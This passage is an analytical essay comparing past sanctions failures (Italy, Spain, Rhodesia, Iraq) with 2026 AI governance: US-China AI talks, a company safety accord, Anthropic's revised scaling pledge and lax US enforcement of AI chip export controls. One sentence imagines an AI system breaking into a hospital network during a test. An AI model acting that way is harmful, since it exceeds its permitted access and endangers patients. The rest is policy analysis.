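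The timing of the oil study is more damaging, because the League could have asked for expert advice in October but waited until February. By the experts' estimate, a universal embargo that began on 18 November would have been fully effective by early March, when Ethiopia still had armies in the field. An embargo that began when the experts reported would have been fully effective only in mid or late May, after the capital had fallen. Commissioning the study earlier would have cost almost nothing and provoked nobody. Indra, citing Baer, says Britain and France deliberately slowed the League while they looked for a peaceful solution elsewhere.

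American oil companies profited from the omission of oil from the sanctions, but they had no say in League policy. The British government gained more from the sanctions themselves than from the omission, since it won the November election as a supporter of the League. France kept its understanding with Italy for a few more months. Britain and France both lost in the end, because the sanctions still drove Italy towards Germany.

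Hoare lost his post after newspapers revealed the Hoare-Laval plan, but the policy changed little. The League still dropped Proposal 4A the next month, and Eden's attempt to revive oil sanctions in March failed even though voters had made their anger plain.

On this evidence, Britain and France deliberately kept the sanctions weak, mainly because they feared war and losing Italy as an ally. This holds whether or not an oil embargo would have worked. Their fear of Italian retaliation suggests they expected an embargo to hurt Italy, despite the official view that it would be ineffective.

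### The US-China dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding

The AI agreements of 2026 are at a much earlier stage, and most contain no restriction to weaken. In May, China confirmed that it would hold formal talks with the United States on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two governments again announced a dialogue, this time with a date. Officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and meet again by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The governments would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

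These are commitments to talk. They put no limit on chips, training or the use of AI, and they give neither side a right to inspect anything. The incident channel comes closest to a practical duty, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, an official in Washington could not tell from the announcement whether to report it, how soon or in what detail, and the government could stay silent without breaking any agreed rule.

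The two sides also published separate accounts. China listed the AI talks as part of an eight-point consensus. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference over this name matters little, but a similar difference over the meaning of "incident" would matter a great deal.

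Trump was open about the limits of the deal. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says that the United States will not be "putting on brakes" and that he does not want to open American AI to China while the United States is ahead. That makes inspections unlikely for now. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue in November but had not said whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

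Trump and Xi reached a further understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. The nearest Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi had said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

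Bessent's descriptions differ too. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then, in the interview reported by The Straits Times, he described a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version might require a person to approve each target an armed drone selects. Under the narrower one, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let AI choose every target for the rest of the day. Neither version defines involvement, so a person who presses a button every few seconds arguably counts as involved.

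Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions humans must continue to make. Otherwise, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without a written text, another government cannot establish what the two leaders promised or whether they have kept their promises.

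### What the companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is at least a written text. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also prevent their models from hacking other systems.
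2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third layer could be an improvement, because AI developers currently do much of their own safety testing. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The agreement's four commitments also give no date for the first audit and do not require companies to publish the results. One company could commission a thorough examination of its most capable model, another could commission a brief review of its paperwork, and both could claim to have complied.

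The signatories do not promise to limit compute, and they name no result that would require them to stop training. All six are American, so the accord does not cover foreign competitors. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same phrase to sum up the terms. The accord itself provides no penalty, though a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face action under consumer-protection law.

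Anthropic had weakened a promise of its own in February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made the pledge and was the only party bound by it, so it could change the terms without anyone else's consent.

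The reasoning behind the new condition resembles that of governments that would not restrain their fishing fleets while others kept fishing. A pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the condition also frees the company from restraint when competition is closest, which is when it will be most tempted to cut corners. Because Anthropic changed the policy openly, the revision is not sabotage in the sense used here. The company can still restrain itself voluntarily, as it did in November when it chose to delay training its next model, but no outside body could have required that delay or can make it last.

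### When a modest first step is not sabotage

Governments have to sign a first agreement before they can strengthen it, and rivals rarely begin by opening their laboratories to each other. The Straits Times reported that Bessent defended the dialogue by saying it could prevent misunderstandings even though the two countries would continue to compete. CBS News reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who have already agreed how to describe an AI incident will find it easier to negotiate rules about such incidents.

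The accord has a similar defence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that the companies will meet to establish common standards and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If all six companies hire competent auditors, legislators will have working examples to copy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments a significant positive step.

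An openly modest text is also not deceptive. Trump said publicly that he would not slow American AI development, so it would be unfair to accuse him of secretly undermining a limit he never proposed. That accusation would become plausible if a government presented the dialogue as a working control on AI, or rejected a clear definition of an incident that the other side was ready to accept.

The League's leaders also defended their sanctions as a first step, and some of them probably meant it. But they had no timetable for the second step, and Italy used the time to prepare. It had begun stockpiling coal in early 1934, and its government took control of coal imports in July 1935 and oil imports in October. Ristuccia notes that sanctions theorists now generally advise starting with the strongest measures, because a target with time to prepare can find other suppliers.

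A first step is therefore more credible if it sets a date and a subject for the next one. The September agreement set a date for more talks but did not commit either side to discuss limits. The accord leaves the question of legislation open indefinitely. Its signatories could start by agreeing on what an audit must cover, which would need neither a new law nor China's consent.

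## Comparing enforcement with promises: Spain, Rhodesia and Iraq

Once a restriction is in force, an analyst can compare what governments promised with what they did, using trade statistics, company files and the findings of official inquiries, which often come years later. Records kept for another purpose are especially useful, since an official who understates a trade to a sanctions committee may still report it accurately to a statistics office. A gap between two records does not prove cheating, because one may cover fewer months, use different prices or define the goods differently.

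The arms ban during the Spanish Civil War, the oil embargo on Rhodesia and the UN sanctions on Iraq were all violated on a large scale, and in each case some of the leading sponsors knew about the violations.

### Spain, 1936–1939

The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, when army officers rose against the Republic's elected government. Within days, Hitler and Mussolini began helping the rebels, known as the Nationalists. France and Britain proposed that other countries stay out, and in August European governments declared they would not send arms to either side. The Non-Intervention Committee, which was supposed to supervise the ban, first met in London in September. It eventually had 27 member states, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, the war's three main foreign suppliers.

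Britain and France feared that the fighting in Spain would draw in the rest of Europe. Britain also hoped to keep Italy away from Germany, and some of its ministers disliked the Republic. The French prime minister, Léon Blum, sympathised with the Republic but worried about losing British support and about unrest in France. Germany and Italy wanted a Nationalist victory, and the ban helped them as long as other countries obeyed it. The Soviet Union supported the Republic, but it also hoped for an alliance with Britain and France, and open intervention might have scared them off.

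During the war Italy sent 72,827 men, 763 aircraft and 157 light tanks. Germany sent the Condor Legion, a force of airmen and tank crews. The Soviet Union began shipping tanks and aircraft to the Republic in the autumn of 1936, and in October it told the committee that it would keep the agreement only as well as the others did. Poland, another member, sold the Republic about $40 million of arms, mostly obsolete and 20–30% overpriced. Brokers handled the sales, using papers that named buyers in other countries, mainly in Latin America. Historians have identified 54 of these shipments from the ports of Danzig and Gdynia.

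The committee had no inspectors for its first seven months. From April 1937, observers watched Spain's land frontiers. Merchant ships from member countries had to pick up an observer on the way to Spain, and the observer watched the crew unload. British, French, German and Italian warships patrolled the coast and checked that each of these ships had its observer. Germany and Italy patrolled the Mediterranean coast held by the Republic, so they were policing supplies to the side they were fighting.

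The patrols had no right to search a cargo and could only report what they saw. Ships that flew the Spanish flag, or the flag of a country outside the agreement, did not have to carry an observer. Nobody checked aircraft, which could fly to Nationalist airfields from Italy. A Polish shipment with papers for Mexico would not have counted as a voyage to Spain.

The four-navy patrol lasted about two months. On 29 May 1937 Republican aircraft bombed the German cruiser *Deutschland* at Ibiza, killing 31 people. Two days later German ships shelled the town of Almería and killed about 20 civilians. Germany and Italy left the patrol for good in June.

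By then the breaches were common knowledge. Republican troops had captured Italian soldiers at Guadalajara in March, and foreign reporters had described the German bombing of Guernica in April. Britain and France could not have stopped German and Italian ships without risking the war they feared, but they could have formally accused the violators or let the Republic, which the ban hurt most, buy arms again. They did neither, although France at times quietly let arms cross its border. They benefited politically rather than commercially, because non-intervention spared them from choosing between the two sides.

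They moved much faster when submarines began sinking merchant ships in the Mediterranean that summer. Nine countries met at Nyon, in Switzerland, on 10 September and agreed within days on naval patrols that would attack the submarines. The sinkings soon declined, though the agreement referred only to piracy and did not name Italy, whose submarines were responsible.

Defenders of non-intervention point out that the war stayed inside Spain. A general European war began only in September 1939, five months after the Nationalists won. But Germany and Italy did not want a general war in 1936 either, so the committee may deserve little credit for containing the conflict.

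### Rhodesia, 1965–1979

The white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence in November 1965 to avoid black majority rule. Britain ruled out an invasion and relied on sanctions. It banned oil supplies on 17 December, and a year later the UN Security Council adopted a British proposal that made an oil embargo binding on all member states. South Africa refused to comply, and so did Portugal, which then ruled neighbouring Mozambique.

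Rhodesia's only refinery received its crude oil through a pipeline from Beira, a port in Mozambique. In April 1966 the UN Security Council authorised Britain to stop tankers bound for Beira, by force if necessary, and the Royal Navy kept up a patrol there until June 1975. Foreign Secretary David Owen told the Commons that no oil had reached the refinery since the end of 1965 (Hansard, 1978). The patrol had closed the cheapest route, but Rhodesia bought refined fuel instead, which came through South Africa and Lourenço Marques, also in Mozambique. No British government was willing to use force in either place.

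British companies were among the suppliers. In a later account in The Insider, a Zimbabwean news site, Owen describes a swap that Shell and BP arranged with the French company Total in 1967. Total supplied Rhodesia, and Shell and BP compensated Total in South Africa. The British companies no longer supplied Rhodesia directly, but the swap did not reduce what Rhodesia received.

The swap lapsed in 1971, and Shell Mozambique, a British-registered company, apparently went back to supplying Rhodesia directly. Owen told the Commons that the oil companies' London offices learned of this only in 1974. They did not inform the government.

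Campaigners and African governments helped force the matter into the open. A submission in the archives of Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement (AAM Archives) cites a new publication on Shell and BP in South Africa, questions in Parliament and complaints from Zambia and Nigeria. Owen, who had by then seen documentary evidence of the swap, appointed the lawyer Thomas Bingham to establish how petroleum had reached Rhodesia since the day of the ban (Hansard, June 1978). Bingham and Gray (1978) had free access to government departments' papers, and their 410-page *Report on the supply of petroleum and petroleum products to Rhodesia* printed the records of ministers' meetings with the companies.

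The main dispute became what ministers had known. A member of the Lords raised the charge that the companies had withheld information from the Commonwealth minister (Hansard, July 1978). But Owen writes that the companies told the government everything about the swap in 1968, and that the government took no steps to consider a prosecution. Harold Wilson, who was prime minister in 1968, told the Commons he was certain that none of the prime ministers, foreign secretaries or energy ministers of the next ten years had known of the traffic (Wilson 1978). His list leaves out the Commonwealth Secretary, who had met the directors of both companies. Owen's and Wilson's accounts could both be true if the information never left one department, but that would not explain why it stopped there.

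Ministers had looked for ways to stop the oil. They discussed several schemes with the companies in 1967, and considered a naval blockade of Lourenço Marques that July and again in March 1968. But the port also supplied Botswana, Swaziland and South Africa's Transvaal province, so the navy would have had to ration fuel rather than stop it. Ministers judged rationing impossible to administer. Holding imports below those countries' normal needs would have meant an economic confrontation with South Africa. Britain had large investments there, and sterling was already in crisis by the end of 1967. Successive governments refused to face that confrontation without other Western countries.

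Owen argued that a British withdrawal would have changed nothing, because other companies were ready to take over. In 1970 Esso offered to supply the entire Rhodesian market at a heavy discount. After reading the government's papers, Owen rejected any charge of complicity or deceit and said that ministers had struggled honestly with the limits they faced.

This is a good defence of the failure to cut off the oil, but not of the secrecy. The government could have told Parliament about the swap without South Africa's consent or any warships. The Labour MP Alexander Lyon put this point to Owen, who declined to judge it. The companies gained by keeping their South African business, and the government was BP's largest shareholder.

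Exposure changed British conduct. In 1976 South Africa's state oil company took over the deliveries to Rhodesia, and the Shell and BP subsidiaries received extra customers in South Africa in return. After Bingham's findings, Owen pressed the companies, which told him they had ended the arrangement. He also referred the details to the public prosecutor. But a list of government files published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation shows that in 1979 the next government was preparing to announce that there would be no further inquiry.

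The United States broke the sanctions more openly. Rhodesia mined chrome, which steelmakers need for stainless steel, and the main alternative supplier was the Soviet Union. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which let American companies import Rhodesian chrome as long as the United States was also buying chrome from communist states. Its supporters said the embargo made the United States dependent on its chief rival. The amendment breached a binding UN resolution, but Congress passed it in public and later repealed it, so it was not sabotage in the sense used here. But Owen said Rhodesian chrome had been reaching the United States for many years before 1971. If American officials knew about those shipments and let them pass, that trade would be a better example of deliberate under-enforcement than the amendment.

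### Iraq, 1990–2003

The Security Council banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait. A sanctions committee of the Council's members supervised the ban and decided by consensus, so any member could block action. From December 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme allowed Iraq to sell oil at prices the UN approved. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, which Iraq could use for food, medicine and other approved purposes.

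After the 2003 war, the UN Secretary-General set up the Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The committee distinguished the bribes that companies paid inside the Programme from the oil that Iraq sold outside it. Iraq could demand bribes because it was free to choose its trading partners. *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) reports that Iraq received surcharges on the oil contracts of 139 companies and kickbacks on the goods contracts of 2,253. Suppliers of goods typically raised their price by 10% and returned the difference to Iraq as a fee for "after-sales service", so the money came out of the UN account. The committee cautions that an agent may have paid without the company's knowledge.

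The figures for sales outside the Programme come mainly from Iraq's state oil marketing organisation, as the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) explains.

| Source of Iraq's illicit income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inside the Programme: fees for "after-sales service" | $1.02 billion |
| Inside the Programme: fees for inland transport | $0.53 billion |
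| Inside the Programme: surcharges on oil | $0.23 billion |
| Outside: oil sold to Jordan, 1991–2003 | nearly $6 billion |
| Outside: oil sold to Turkey | at least $0.77 billion |
| Outside: oil sold to Syria | more than $2.81 billion |
| Outside: sales beyond any border trade agreement | more than $1 billion |

Sales outside the Programme therefore brought in about $10.6 billion, roughly six times the $1.8 billion made inside it. The inquiry's evidence to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee put the total at $12.8 billion, including $2.6 billion from inside the Programme. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a 2004 CIA investigation that found $1.7 billion in kickbacks and surcharges and $10.9 billion in smuggling. By all three estimates, the outside trade was at least about four times as large as the inside trade.

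Press accounts can be unclear about who bought the oil. Democracy Now! (2005) attributed almost $11 billion to oil smuggled through Jordan and Turkey, but those two countries account for less than $7 billion in the table. Much of the rest went through Syria, and the United States treated that trade very differently.

#### Jordan's two sets of figures

Jordan bought more than 85% of its crude oil from Iraq in 1990. It told the UN that the sanctions would cost it at least $1.5 billion a year, and its ambassador said no state should have to "commit economic suicide". Saudi Arabia reportedly cut off oil supplies to Jordan that September. In May 1991 Jordan announced that it would keep importing Iraqi oil, offered to report the quantities monthly, and said the oil would only pay off Iraq's debts.

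The sanctions committee "took note" of the imports until Jordan could find another supplier, but neither approved nor refused them. Nobody recorded what "took note" meant, and the letter to Jordan did not mention the debt or the monthly reports.

Paul Conlon, a UN official, later noticed that Jordan was also sending much higher oil figures to the UN's trade statistics office. The inquiry continued his comparison and added the Iraqi figures.

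| Jordan's imports of Iraqi oil, $ million | Jordan's reports to the sanctions committee | UN trade statistics | Iraqi oil records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 135 | 269 | 334 |
| 1992 | 256 | 426 | 472 |
| 1993 | 249 | 438 | 405 |
| 1994 | 373 | 407 | 378 |

Jordan did not report every month in 1991 and 1992. If its imports in the missing months matched the average for the others, they could account for the whole gap in those two years, although Conlon wrote that the contradiction remained after he had allowed for them. In 1993 Jordan reported every month, and its total was still $189 million short. Iraq gave Jordan some of the oil free, so part of the difference may reflect how officials priced it, and a letter to Jordan might have settled the question.

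Conlon's memorandum of December 1993 reached the committee's chairman and the French, British and American representatives. He warned that any thorough researcher could repeat his work from public data. He also roughly estimated that Iraq's debt would have been paid off by April 1992, and that the trade was therefore now earning Iraq money. The committee's records show no discussion of the memorandum. Jordan sent no reports between October 1994 and March 1997.

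#### Who tolerated the trade

American law forbade aid to countries that broke the Iraq sanctions unless the president decided that the aid was in the national interest. Presidents waived the ban for Jordan every year from 1991 to 2002, and Jordan received at least $2.4 billion in American aid between 1991 and 2003. According to the justification for one waiver, Jordan "has continued to import oil from Iraq". A British official told the inquiry that everyone knew of the Jordanian exception and tolerated it because the British and American governments wanted them to.

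Turkey received similar treatment. By the summer of 1998 about 850 Turkish trucks a day were reportedly entering Iraq, many returning with fuel. UN inspectors at the Zakho crossing had orders to check only Programme goods. When *The New York Times* reported on the traffic that June, an American official said that the international community, not just the United States, had decided not to object.

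The last large deal came just before the invasion of 2003. In February and March, a Jordanian company acting for its government loaded 7.7 million barrels at Khor al-Amaya, a terminal in the Persian Gulf. It paid about $7 a barrel, when the market price was about $26. Tanker crews at the official terminal could see the loading through binoculars, and oil flowed more slowly to their own ships because both terminals used the same pipeline. UN contractors alerted the American navy's liaison office. An officer there passed on the warning and later told the inquiry, "Those people that did know about it weren't very interested." *The Wall Street Journal* described the shipments on 21 February, but the loading went on into March. The Iraqi government received $54 million for oil that could have earned about $200 million for humanitarian goods if it had been sold through the Programme.

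US officials therefore knew about the trade and had said so in writing. Monitoring Jordan's oil imports would not have done the real harm that stopping them would have. In early 1991 the sanctions committee discussed monitoring the border, and Jordan welcomed further UN visits, yet the inquiry found no sign that monitoring ever began. Press reports about the trade made little difference. Jordan got cheap oil, Saddam Hussein got an income, and the United States kept a friendly government on Iraq's border.

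American officials defended their policy by saying Jordan was essential to peace in the region and aid would encourage it to enforce the sanctions. The trade with Turkey also gave an income to the Kurds of northern Iraq, who were largely outside Saddam's control. Volcker told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the Programme had some success in feeding Iraqis and keeping weapons of mass destruction from Saddam. An exception for Jordan may well have been sensible, but the Security Council never openly granted one, so it never set a limit on the quantity, required payment in goods or inspected what Jordan sent back. In 2002 Jordan began paying partly in cash, and the officials the inquiry interviewed said they had not known.

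The evidence of intent is much weaker for the bribes inside the Programme. The inquiry found that nobody had sent the sanctions committee a detailed enough investigation of the kickbacks to prompt action. Britain and the United States did act against the oil surcharges by insisting on setting the price after loading, which made it hard for traders to know in advance whether they could afford a surcharge. The kickbacks continued until 2003, when American auditors found possible overpricing in at least 48% of the 759 contracts they examined.

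### Warning signs

The same signs recur across these cases, with different goods and different governments.

- **Inspectors may look at only part of the traffic.** Observers in Spain, the navy off Beira and the UN staff at Zakho could all do their jobs properly while the forbidden goods went past them or by another route. An analyst should map every route before judging the inspectors' record on one.
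- **Nobody answers the reports.** Jordan hired the British firm Lloyd's Register to inspect cargo at Aqaba, its only major port. In November 2000 Lloyd's told the sanctions committee that since August it had released more than 700,000 bottles of whiskey to Iraq as "foodstuffs", because Jordanian customs defined them that way. The committee's notes show no reaction. Jordan ended the contract that year, and members stopped asking about a replacement after June 2001.
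- **A decision leaves the legal position unclear.** Turkey asked in 1996 for permission to import Iraqi oil. The committee kept postponing the request, and the trucks kept crossing. A refusal would have obliged members to act, while approval would have set a precedent for other countries.
- **The supplier changes but the supply does not.** In Rhodesia the swap with Total and the later exchange of customers both let companies deny that they were supplying the country. Checking the total that reaches the target is therefore more useful than checking the conduct of each company.
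- **Enforcement depends on who the offender is.** When Syria reopened an oil pipeline from Iraq in November 2000, the United States and Britain tried to bring all of Iraq's border trade into the Programme. Russia, France and China would not accept their proposals, and the committee could not even agree to send Syria a letter.

Any of the first four can result from poor drafting, too few staff or a deadlocked committee. Selective enforcement is harder to excuse, because a government that pursues one offender has shown that it has the information and the will to act, so it could at least have tried to pursue the other.

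## Testing a sponsor's conduct: US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has repeatedly revised its controls on AI chips since October 2022, sometimes to tighten them and sometimes to let more chips through. Most of the evidence of under-enforcement concerns two gaps: the government was slow to act on suspected diversion (when controlled goods reach a forbidden user after an apparently lawful sale) through a company in Singapore, and it let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import.

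### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The Biden administration ordered Nvidia to stop selling its most powerful AI chips to China in 2022. The official reason, according to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, was the risk that the Chinese military would use them. The rules of October 2022 applied only to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the H100 and legally sold the result in China as the H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped considering link speed, so the H800 needed a licence too.

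Nvidia then designed the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast as the H20. That gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,370 (15,840 ÷ 6.69), less than half the 4,800 threshold. The H20 also stays under the limit on performance per unit of chip area because it is as large as an H100 but much slower.

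These limits did not cover memory. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs a House committee on China, wrote in July 2025 that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese firms could make, particularly in its high-bandwidth memory. Fast memory is especially useful for inference, which means running a trained model.

Designing a product to fit a legal limit is not evasion, so an analyst should look at how the sponsor responds to the product. The Bureau took a year to act on the H800. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, about eighteen months after the rule that Nvidia had designed it to satisfy. In July, the administration decided to let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies could already get chips that were as good or better, according to *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, a report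 in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Some of their colleagues objected in private.

Moolenaar proposed replacing the fixed limit with one that stays slightly above the best chip China can produce in quantity. American firms could then compete with Chinese ones without giving China much that it could not make itself. But somebody would have to estimate Chinese production, and a sponsor that wanted more sales could choose a high estimate.

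### The worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with terms that varied by country tier. It also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced the rule. Because the announcement was public, this was a change of policy rather than sabotage.

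Abandoning the rule removed a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and Malaysia, and the government took eighteen months to impose another. In the month of the announcement, Commerce investigators were asking Nvidia for records of its sales to a Singaporean company they suspected of diversion. Officials may have had good reasons to drop a worldwide rule, but the department already had grounds for keeping a narrower one in South-East Asia.

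### Licensed sales to China

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 to China, with the US government collecting a 25% fee. Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) described the decision as a major shift from Biden's policy. The H200 is as fast as the H100, with more memory, and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The Bureau's January 2026 rule then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

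Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected that the sales contradicted the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act makes it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Meeks pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications".

Eleven months later, on 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Act to make the licence data public. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the Bureau approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about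 26%, and the rest may include pending applications as well as refusals.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* names four buyers that the Pentagon alleges have Chinese military backing: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. If Alibaba ran its 75,000 H200s at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 70 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

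Most of these chips may never have reached China. Mathur notes that the documents list the orders as "not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, told Mast's committee that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what the government was willing to allow than of what China received.

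In 2021, the same committee released figures for two Chinese technology companies under trade restrictions. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports 301 approvals worth almost $103 billion in about six months. The Bureau made a similar point then, replying that approvals alone could not show whether its policy was working. That is reasonable, but Congress and the public could judge the policy better if they regularly saw approvals, refusals and deliveries. In December 2025, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked to be told of each H200 approval within 48 hours.

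The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to sell through possible fronts for chip smugglers. A licence application that names a suspicious intermediary does not prove that the intermediary smuggled anything or that Nvidia knew.

### Eleven officers for overseas checks

Once chips leave the United States, the government relies partly on end-use checks, which are official visits or inquiries to confirm that the goods are where the seller said they would be. At a House hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the Bureau had only 11 officers doing these checks overseas. Alibaba's licensed H200s alone would fill more than 9,000 servers of eight chips each.

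David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, confirmed at the hearing that smugglers were moving AI chips. He wanted more agents, analysts and overseas officers. He agreed that waiting a year for a check in China would be unreasonable, but said he had seen no evidence that China was blocking requests for that long. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports that the Bureau's funding was about $191 million, while its penalties, forfeitures and restitution came to roughly $278 million in fiscal year 2025.

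Peters also suggested that penalties start at four times the value of the illegal sale. A seller who expected a one-in-five chance of detection would face an expected penalty of 80% of the sale price, more than the profit on most trades. This would make a small staff more effective, but only if the Bureau could identify the seller and collect the penalty.

The shortage is real, and Congress, which approves the budget, shares responsibility. It can explain missed shipments and late visits, but not easily a failure to act on a company that officials have already investigated and visited.

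### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Investigators suspected it of diverting them to China, which it denies. The official dates in the table come from the Department of Justice's joint statement with Commerce (2026). The allegation about the email comes from *The New York Times*, as relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

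| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials visit the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly emails the Commerce agents |
| 8–9 November 2026 | Press reports make the case a political scandal |
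| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist |

In the email, the lawyer reportedly wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact the agents about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the message to Kessler, who told them to keep working and follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

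The joint statement doesn't mention the email or a pause, and says only that Justice took the lead after the June visit. The two accounts are compatible because prosecutors often take over a case that may lead to charges, and they may not want another agency questioning the same witnesses. Neither account establishes that Nvidia caused the transfer. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

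The scandal began with reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He admitted it. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, but MeriTalk reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. China called the accusation groundless.

#### Seventeen months without a listing

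Companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, need a licence for any goods under US export rules. For Megaspeed, the Bureau will refuse licences by default. Officials did not have to prove diversion to list the company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the Bureau cited only a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. The Bureau probably had enough evidence of risk after the visit in June 2025, but took another seventeen months to act.

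The delay has two possible defences. A listing may have seemed less urgent because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but Nvidia could have reversed that decision, and it didn't bind other sellers. Prosecutors may also have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, although an official visit and an interview with the chief executive had presumably done that already.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. When Commerce later listed the company, McGuire criticized the listing for lacking "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The label matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. McGuire thought the omission could be an oversight or deliberate. Tom's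 Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission may have little effect.

### Why the remote-access gap stayed open

The rented chips were in data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce on 15 November of leaving this route open despite warnings. She cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips overseas.

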